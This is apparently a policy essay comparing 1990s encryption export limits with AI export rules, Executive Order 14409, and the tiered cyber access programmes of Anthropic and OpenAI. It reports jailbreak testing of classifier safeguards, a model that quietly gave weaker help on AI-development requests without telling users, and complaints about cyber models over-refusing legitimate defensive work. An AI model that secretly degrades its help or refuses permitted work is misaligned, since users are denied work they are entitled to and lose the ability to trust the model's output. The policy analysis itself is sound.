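Clipper appealed to manufacturers mainly because they could export it freely. American law treated other strong encryption as a munition, so anyone who sold it abroad, or even offered it as a free download, needed a State Department licence. In the early 1990s, mass-market software could usually pass a simplified review if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. From the end of 1996, a company could also export 56-bit products if it promised to develop key recovery, a later name for escrow.

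A published limit on key length was easy to apply, because engineers could count the bits and know whether a planned product qualified before they wrote any code. The government did not have to reveal how quickly it could search keys or whose messages it read. Foreign buyers could still guess from the limit that the NSA could break the permitted ciphers, since it was unlikely to approve one that it could not break. Officials also kept considerable discretion, because they decided case by case on products above the limit.

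The difference between the two lengths looks small until one works it out:

2⁵⁶ / 2⁴⁰ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536

EFF's machine would take 9.5 days to search all the 56-bit keys but only about 12.5 seconds to search all the 40-bit keys. Software that met the 40-bit limit offered almost no protection against anyone with such a machine. Blaze writes that the threat of losing the export market discouraged companies from building strong encryption into their products, so the policy weakened security for Americans as well as foreigners. The rule was clear but bad for security. Because the key lengths were public, EFF could build a machine to show how little they protected, whereas critics of a classified limit would not have known which claim to test.

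The rules also failed to keep strong encryption inside the United States. EFF cited a December 1997 count that found DES in 281 foreign products and 466 American ones. Foreign customers whom American companies had to turn away could buy from foreign competitors. EFF published the design of its machine only as a printed book, because putting it on the Internet might have been a crime. COSIC, a research group at KU Leuven in Belgium, then scanned the code from the book, according to its *EFF DES Cracker Source Code*.

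Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, also challenged the restrictions in court. Officials had told him that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, and he sued in 1995 with EFF's support. In May 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled, two to one, that the licensing rules were a prior restraint on speech, partly because they gave officials too much discretion and offered no adequate route to a court. The court then withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules to let companies export mass-market products with strong encryption.

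Bernstein's case therefore put pressure on the government without creating a binding precedent. The export rules cover code, but the case did not settle how far the First Amendment lets them go. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* goes further, treating the disputes of the 1990s as having settled that the government can control intangible code. The foreign products would have undermined the export limits whichever way the larger panel had ruled.

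Law enforcement had warned that criminals would benefit if the government gave up trying to control encryption. In 2011 Blaze checked the latest official report on criminal wiretaps, which covered 3,194 wiretaps. Police encountered encryption in six cases, and it did not stop them from getting the evidence in any. They could often get the unencrypted text, or the keys, from a suspect's computer. These numbers are reassuring but limited, because police may not request a wiretap they expect to be useless, and the report doesn't cover the NSA's foreign intelligence, which was a major reason for the export limits.

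### A published number for AI

In June 2026 the government used export law against Anthropic's models without any figure comparable to key length. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) criticised the export order for having no agreed threshold, and judged that the classified benchmark the President had ordered ten days earlier was almost certainly unfinished. De Mooy wants a public screen, a "bit-length equivalent for AI", to be used alongside classified tests. Officials would either list the capabilities that trigger a review, such as automated cyberattacks, or set a limit on compute. They would revise the screen as the technology changed.

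AI capability, however, has no single measure like key length. For a given cipher, each additional key bit doubles the work of a brute-force attack, whoever carries it out. A model may be excellent at finding software flaws but poor at chemistry, and it may do much better with new tools. De Mooy accepts much of this, calling compute a screen and denying that it defines risk.

But key length was only a screen too. DES with badly chosen S-boxes would have been weaker with the same 56-bit key, and Clipper's 80-bit key did not worry the government because the government held a copy. Users could also get around the limit with an ordinary DES product. Coppersmith describes encrypting a message with DES under one key, decrypting the result under a second, and encrypting it again under the first, which raises the number of possible keys from 2⁵⁶ to 2¹¹². Similarly, a developer could get around a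 compute threshold by further training a model that fell below it.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to mistakes. If the export rules stopped a poor cipher because it had a long key, the seller lost money but no dangerous product got out. A compute threshold can let through a small but dangerous model, which is a more serious mistake. A developer can also update a model on its servers at any time, while an exported program keeps its key length, so someone would have to check the model again after each major change. Tech Policy Press notes that export law deals with separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas users reach a frontier model continuously over the Internet.

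De Mooy would therefore combine the public trigger with tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for important changes after training, and a power to update the criteria. DES shows why the power to update matters. George said that its evaluators made no provision for lengthening the key because they did not expect anyone to use DES for so long.

Because no single measure shows whether a model is dangerous, one number should not decide the question. The government can still publish its triggers for review, since a developer can check a model against several limits almost as easily as against one. It could, for example, review any model that used more than 10²⁶ operations in training or that completed a specified type of simulated network attack. Developers whose models met neither condition would know that they could release them without asking, much as software companies knew that a 40-bit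 key was within the export limit.

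## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule: published tiers by country

In January 2025 the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three groups and set numerical limits on how much American computing power most of them could buy. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The department abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

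The United States already restricted chip sales to China and Russia, but the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* noted that some of those controls had loopholes. For example, a Chinese company could rent time on American chips in a third country. Officials responded by requiring a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions for buyers they trusted.

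### Country groups and caps

| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | The United States and 18 others | No cap, and no licence for most buyers with headquarters in the group | No licence for companies with headquarters in the group |
| Middle group | About 120 countries | Officials normally approve licences up to a national cap | Officials normally refuse |
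| Embargoed group | Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau | Officials normally refuse | Officials normally refuse |

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the regulatory text, which lists the partners by name: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. A buyer's tier depended on where it was headquartered as well as where it was located, so a Chinese company's data centre in Germany fell into the embargoed group.

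The caps used a unit called total processing performance, or TPP. It is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP

Each country in the middle group could receive 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to the end of 2027:

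790,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 50,000 chips

The cap could double if the country's government gave the United States satisfactory assurances. A single buyer could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. These orders did not count towards the national cap, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

The rule's control on model weights began at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. At their rated speed, the 50,000 H100s in a country's allocation would perform that many operations in about 23 days, while the 1,700 allowed under the small-order exemption would need nearly two years. The exemption was therefore too small for frontier training, but a country that put its whole allocation into one cluster could have trained a model at the threshold within months, even at a realistic fraction of the rated speed.

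Larger buyers could apply to become validated end users, which meant that officials vetted the company and its data centres. There were two programmes:

- A national validated end user could build in one approved country. Its limit rose each quarter to about 5.06 billion TPP in 2027, or 320,000 H100s, and did not count towards the national cap.
- A universal validated end user had to have its headquarters in a partner country, and could build anywhere outside the embargoed group. It could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the partner countries and no more than 7% in any one country there. An American company also had to keep at least half at home.

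The national cap applied mainly to buyers that officials had not vetted. Validated companies could not train a controlled model outside the partner countries without permission. Companies could read the security conditions before they applied, including a ban on windows in server rooms and a 15-minute response time for intruder alarms. The caps were less useful for long-term planning, because officials intended to review them every year after 2027, and a data centre lasts longer than that.

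### Weights and the exclusion of open models

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was the same as in Executive Order 14110, but it could move. The rule exempted any closed model trained with less compute than was needed to match the best model whose weights were already public. This was sensible, since there is little point in guarding weights when anyone can download an equally good model, but it made the threshold harder to predict because the comparison depended on "widely used benchmarks" that the text did not name. A developer could, however, ask the department to confirm that a model fell below the threshold.

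Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the rule exempted open-weight models altogether. A company could therefore need a licence to copy its weights to a server in Brazil, but not to publish them worldwide, including in Brazil and China. The exemption removed a possible First Amendment dispute over publication. It also left the most complete way of giving a model away outside the rule, a gap that would matter little only while the best open models were behind the closed ones.

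Foreigners could still use models whose weights were restricted. The conditions for validated companies expressly allowed those companies to offer access over the Internet, so a bank in India could send questions to a model that it could not host. Permanent employees of any nationality at companies from partner countries could also work with controlled weights, whereas the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models covered the company's own foreign staff.

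### A public rule without prior public comment

The department's authority came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government control exports for national security and foreign policy reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally publishes a draft rule, invites comments and answers them, and people harmed by the final rule can ask a court to overturn it as arbitrary. The export statute, reproduced in Justia's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts the department from the sections on rulemaking and judicial review, with exceptions that mainly concern penalties. A company can still claim that a control violates the Constitution, as Bernstein did over his encryption program, but it can't make the usual argument that officials ignored the evidence.

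Mark and Scher want Congress to give AI regulators an exemption from public comment similar to the one export officials already have. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, used its exemption for the diffusion rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register. BIS then accepted comments until mid-May and logged 67 of them (BIS, 2025). An earlier export statute contained the same exemption but also expressed Congress's wish that, where practicable, officials propose new controls and hear from the public before the controls take effect (Justia, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*).

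Officials have a reason to impose export controls quickly, because buyers can stock up if a limit is announced months in advance. But the department gave companies four months to comply with most of this rule anyway, so it is hard to see what it would have lost by hearing objections to a draft first.

### Objections and replies

Oracle and Nvidia warned that the rule would push foreign buyers towards Chinese chips. Seven Republican senators made the same argument in a letter to the Commerce Secretary in April. Oracle's Ken Glueck also criticised the rule for putting Israel in the same tier as Yemen, according to Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs*. He could make that criticism because the list was public.

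American partners and allies also protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They had reason to object, because the list left 17 of the European Union's 27 members out of the top group, including NATO allies Poland and Portugal. A German cloud company with universal status could have put at most 7% of its computing power in Poland, although the two countries share a single market.

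BIS argued in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) that the rule would advance AI innovation while protecting national security. The rule's terms partly rebut the industry's complaint, because small buyers needed no licence and vetted buyers could obtain hundreds of thousands of chips. The warning about Chinese substitutes also holds only if Chinese manufacturers had comparable chips to spare. In November 2026, even the Trump administration named five countries from the middle group as likely routes for diverting chips to China. This supports controls on those five countries, but it gives little support for a cap on others in the group, such as Portugal.

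### Eighteen months between announcement and repeal

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told his staff not to enforce them, and the department promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) noted that the department gave no date for the replacement and did not describe it.

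BIS published the formal rescission on 19 November 2026, as part of a new rule on remote access to chips. For the previous eighteen months, the Diffusion Rule had stayed in the regulations while officials declined to enforce it. The published law therefore contained licence requirements that did not apply in practice, and companies had to rely on an announcement that officials could have withdrawn. Morrison Foerster note that companies were also unsure about parts of the rule that restated older guidance. The new rule kept some of the Diffusion Rule, including an exception for chip manufacturing, but removed the control on weights and the validated-user programmes for data centres.

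The rule did not last, even though it was published. An agency that wants to repeal an ordinary regulation usually has to propose the repeal, take comments and give reasons that a court can review. This rule was exempt from those requirements, so the Biden administration could impose it quickly and its successor could drop it quickly. An act of Congress would have been much harder to undo, and a rule that the affected companies and allies had helped to shape probably would have been too.

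### Deals with single governments and single licences

While the old rule was still formally in place, the administration negotiated access country by country. Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chip company, received licences to supply Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The licences reportedly required the buying country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. This condition may benefit the American economy, but it does not stop chips from reaching China.

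The public knows about this condition from press reports. The export statute keeps individual licences confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the two countries got equal terms or what a third country would have to offer. Under the Diffusion Rule, however, a government in the middle tier could look up its cap and see that its neighbour had the same one.

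In early 2026 the department tried to turn the Gulf approach into a general rule. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported that White House regulatory reviewers received a draft in late February. The department did not publish it, but Tom's Hardware described its main terms. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get quick approval. Medium-sized buyers would need permission to apply and have to accept inspections. An operator planning 200,000 or more in one country would need assurances from its government and have to invest in the United States. The department denied that it was returning to the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". In March the draft disappeared from the government's tracking website without explanation.

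Sales to China, which officials would normally have refused under the Diffusion Rule, followed a more open procedure. In January 2026, BIS moved chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, to case-by-case review. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the published conditions. Exporters must identify certain remote users, show that American buyers have enough supply, and have the chips tested by a third party in the United States. Exporters can prepare for these conditions, but meeting them does not guarantee a licence, and outsiders do not see how officials weigh one application against another.

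### The rule of November 2026

The rule that formally ended the Diffusion Rule also has a published threshold. Exporters need a licence for any data centre, wherever it is, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from embargoed countries. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and less than half of what one buyer could have imported without a licence under the Diffusion Rule.

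Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the supplier reports the shipment. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals involving only certain preapproved entities. Exports to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Poland and Portugal are better off than in 2025 because they no longer face a cap. Malaysia has no cap either, but its own companies can't look up how many chips they may expect, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains.

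It is also uncertain whether the new rule has a stronger legal basis. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no chip, software or technology. BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, but Congress has not passed it. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale therefore questions whether the statute supports every part of the rule, and sees signs of a split within the government. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. As in 2025, BIS put the rule into force before taking public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027.

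## Access tiers set by Anthropic and OpenAI

The Diffusion Rule let foreigners use restricted models over the Internet, so it left developers to decide what each customer could do with them. Since early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have sorted customers through their own programmes. They started with chosen partners and identity checks, and by the autumn both had published fairly detailed conditions for admission.

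### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

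Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme, but other organisations had no systematic way to request access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that these organisations spent two months lobbying the company.

Anthropic gave a rough criterion when it added about 150 organisations in June. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favours large suppliers. A hospital group with two million patients would fall far short, however weak its defences.

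### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic first offered a model in Fable and Mythos versions on 9 June, releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Fable's safeguards are classifiers, like the one Anthropic built for nuclear questions. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The classifiers also screen for distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers.

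Anthropic reported that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But a biologist would have run into them far more often, because Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to the older model.

Mythos 5 also has safeguards, but Glasswing partners received it without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version that kept the cyber safeguards but removed those for biology and chemistry. This arrangement resembles the need-to-know rule for classified information.

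The division between Fable and Mythos holds only if users can't get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way to defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks preventing every such jailbreak is probably impossible and hopes to make them slow and costly enough to catch. It therefore keeps all traffic on models of this class, including Fable, for 30 days, then deletes it in almost all cases. It promises not to train models on this data and logs each time a person looks at it.

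Fable also had a limit on requests about building advanced AI, and at first it gave worse help with them without telling the user. Anthropic had described this safeguard in the system card, the technical report released with the model, but few users read system cards. Even if a rule is public, users can't challenge a restriction when they don't know it has affected them. After sharp criticism, Anthropic changed the limit so that the model refuses the request or hands it to a weaker model, and tells the user either way, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

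### Anthropic's cyber tiers

On 6 October Anthropic split its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered a single level of access, into three tiers. It also announced that Glasswing members would move into the highest tier.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
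| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the conditions for access. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

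For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for evidence that the applicant does authorised security testing professionally. A testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published flaw. A smaller firm without these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted report, contract or client reference. The organisation must also attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. An attestation is a weaker check than an inspection, but a company that makes a false one risks losing access.

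Anthropic requires data retention to monitor for misuse, though organisations with an existing exemption can keep that exemption for internal work. It bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. It warns that its classifiers may block permitted work.

All three tiers include Mythos models. In April about 50 organisations could use one, but now a freelance bug hunter with a paid account and a passport can apply. Verified users therefore now differ mainly in what the model will do for them, rather than in which model they have.

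### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI started with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work. The company named some of the organisations it admitted, including US Bank and the security company Zscaler. It also gave the American and British government testing bodies access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, an early restricted model.

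Many defenders still complained of refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August OpenAI reorganised access under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives defenders a general model, at first GPT-5.6 Sol, without OpenAI's external filters, though the model still refuses some requests because of its training. Daybreak Red offers separate models that OpenAI trained to do security work and refuse less.

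OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the results of an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier restricted model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

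Removing the outer filters made almost no difference for these requests. But OpenAI designed the test around advanced work, so the 2.0% doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence. Much of what Red users gain is permission rather than greater skill. The Red model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on one benchmark, but Sol scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws.

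OpenAI requires individuals to pass a government ID check and a "know your customer" check like those at banks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, which stops a thief with a stolen password from using their account. Organisations go through a separate intake, and OpenAI adds legal terms and attestations to their contracts. OpenAI lists monitoring among its controls but is less specific than Anthropic about what it keeps and for how long.

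OpenAI used the same structure for GPT-6 Astra. It delayed the model in August because of the hacking ability Astra had shown in testing. *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September, named Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI then began releasing it. Ordinary users and Daybreak Blue users get Astra with standard safeguards, although Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to OpenAI's help pages, only Red users get reduced refusals on Astra. Another model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval, and customers can reach it only from network addresses that OpenAI has listed. Unlike Anthropic, which had kept Mythos Preview from the public altogether, OpenAI released Astra and held back some of its functions.

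### Who decides inside the companies

Each company has a published policy for judging how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In its April 2025 version, models at the High level needed safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also needed them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, the company's leaders accepted or rejected the recommendations, and a board committee oversaw their decisions.

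Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Before a rewrite in February 2026, the policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. Under both policies, the company's own executives or staff decided whether a model was safe enough to sell.

The companies publish more about their models than about applicants for access. Anthropic released a system card with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and corrected it two days later, listing the changes. OpenAI announced that it had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High but not Critical and promised a system card "at a later date", so customers could use the model before outsiders could read the full evidence for that rating.

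OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once found a fault in its own verification process, removed access from the people affected, apologised, and told them to apply again with no guarantee of success. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, and reserves "sole discretion" to narrow or withdraw access if it sees policy violations. Neither company's instructions include a way to appeal to anyone outside the company.

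### Flaws found, confirmed and fixed

Anthropic's case for early access rests mainly on the flaws that Mythos Preview has found. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times without catching it. The maintainers have fixed both.

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports a total of more than 10,000 serious flaws and gives separate figures for two partners. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the Internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, though it may also have searched harder the second time. Mozilla's figure is the more useful of the two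 because it counts repairs. Anthropic did not say how many of the total had been fixed.

Anthropic's own search of open-source software is easier to follow, because the company publishes a count for each stage. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November, which include findings by other Claude models:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
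| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

The reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, some of which may be false alarms. The 94% confirmation rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that the firms have not reviewed, because Anthropic sends serious ones for review first. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "confirmed" includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. It is harder to judge how serious a flaw is than whether it is real. Of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, reviewers had confirmed by May that 91% were real, but only 62% were that serious.

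The share of reported flaws that maintainers have fixed has risen slowly. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list, recorded the count for 22 May:

97 / 1,596 ≈ 6%

By November it was

629 / 5,087 ≈ 12%

VulnCheck (2026), a security company, calculated a much lower fix rate five months into the project: 202 fixes for 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. That calculation is unfair to Anthropic because it counts every unreviewed candidate as a flaw awaiting repair. But even a 12% fix rate leaves more than 4,400 reported flaws with no known fix. The true number of unfixed flaws is probably somewhat lower, since maintainers sometimes fix a bug without announcing it, though a published fix doesn't protect users until they install it.

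Many of these maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A large company can assign staff to fix its own code, so Glasswing's head start has probably done more for Firefox than for a small library that one person maintains part-time.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, found the low number of repairs suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), he called it "a big problem" that Anthropic withheld details and asked for trust. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic cites the UK AI Security Institute, which reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. That is good evidence of skill at attacking, but it doesn't show whether Mythos finds more flaws than other models.

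Anthropic partly answers the complaint about trust by publishing a hash for each finding it reports or plans to report. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from the full description. Nobody can work back from it to the flaw, so Anthropic can keep dangerous details secret. Changing even one letter of the description would produce a different hash, so when Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. However, a hash can't show that an unpublished finding is real.

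### Arguments over company control

Companies can change access tiers quickly. Anthropic went from a closed partner list to three tiers with published conditions in six months, while the Commerce Department took eighteen months to formally repeal the Diffusion Rule. Developers also know how their safeguards work and can see how people use their models, whereas a regulator would have to ask the company for this information. After researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing legitimate work, OpenAI trained its successor to refuse less.

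The companies also have a commercial interest in whom they admit. Axios pointed out that selective access lets them sell their most capable models while keeping those models from the public. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the first Glasswing partners, compete with security companies that did not get Mythos Preview. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were partners and also offered the model to other participants through their cloud services. Anthropic can reply that it subsidised the partners' use and gave up sales by turning other customers away. There is no evidence that it chose partners to help its business, but it has published too little about the selection for outsiders to rule that out.

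In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be ideal for this kind of work in the medium term. Under its October programme, the company still makes the decision, though it reviews applications for the highest tier with the American government.

Small defenders have gained the most from the later changes. Individuals can apply to both companies, and in August Anthropic created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). A clinic with no security staff could do little with Mythos on its own, but it can hire a security firm that Anthropic has approved to use Claude for clients, provided that the firm's staff operate the model and review the results.

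But far more people and organisations need access than the programmes cover. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In a joint report quoted by CyberScoop, three security bodies warned that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers who use AI to find flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

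Foreign institutions have had uneven access. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. A defender in an excluded country can't gain access by providing better evidence of its identity or purpose, so it has to rely on less capable tools or on patches from suppliers that have access.

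## Executive Order 14409: a classified benchmark and an unpublished framework

The American government had no formal say when Anthropic chose the first partners for Mythos Preview in April 2026. President Trump gave it one on 2 June by signing Executive Order 14409, which led to the classified cyber benchmark and the unpublished, voluntary framework for submitting models.

An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each model. Trump rejected it in May, hours before the planned signing, and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. His adviser David Sacks called the cut to 30 days a "game changer", because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

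The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a month may be too short to find every risk. A month is probably long enough to run a set of benchmarks, though. That summer, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, finished assessing a new Chinese model 22 days after its release.

### Section 3 of the order

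The main provisions are in section 3, which takes up less than a page of Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The agencies build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
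2. They share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order gives the NSA Director the central role but is unclear about what he decides. It assigns him "such a determination", in consultation with other officials, after a sentence that covers measuring models, setting the threshold and sharing the results. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes this to mean the final decision on each model. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), interprets it as covering both the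 standard and its application, and objects that nobody outside the process could catch a mistake. Senator Ted Budd, who otherwise supported the NSA's involvement, wrote to two White House officials that he understood the agencies to set the threshold and the Director to decide when to share assessments (Budd, 2026). A company disputing a designation would therefore first have to establish who made it.

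Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said that a company can decline to join the programme but can't refuse the label. That is true of a released model, which the NSA can test without the developer's help. But the agency would normally need the developer to hand over an unreleased closed model before testing it. The order attaches no duties to the label. The order may even benefit small defenders, because in section 2 Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate.

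The order's 30 days come before a model's release to the other partners, which can be much earlier than its public release. Many reports described them instead as a period before public release. The government therefore gets to see a covered model before the companies that will use it to repair their software. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April and released Claude Fable 5, its first public model of that class, on 9 June. Thirty days before the partners' access was 8 March, and 30 days before the public release was 10 May, when the partners had already had Mythos Preview for a month. The order doesn't set how long the partners have a model before everyone else, and it gives no date to count back from when a model goes straight to the public.

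The order's only guidance on choosing partners is the purpose of early access, which is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A power company and an antivirus firm would both serve that purpose, but so would most of their competitors. An applicant can't tell from the order why officials might prefer one company over another.

Two clauses limit the order's legal force. Under the first, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The clause does not limit the government's powers under other laws, and ten days after the order the government used export law to make Anthropic suspend two models. Companies that saw this might hesitate to decline a voluntary review. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", meaning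 that developers would wait for the government's consent even though no law required it.

Under the other clause, in section 5, the order gives no one a right to enforce it in court against the government. Presidents put this clause in most executive orders. A developer therefore cannot use the order to demand its test results, hold officials to the 30 days or contest a designation, and would have to rely on some other law.

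### How the framework stayed private

On Monday 3 August, a White House official announced that the framework had been complete by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, Axios reported. The next day, officials presented the final version to selected companies, including those three, Meta and Nvidia. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies that are supposed to follow the framework have been relying on memory, according to Axios.

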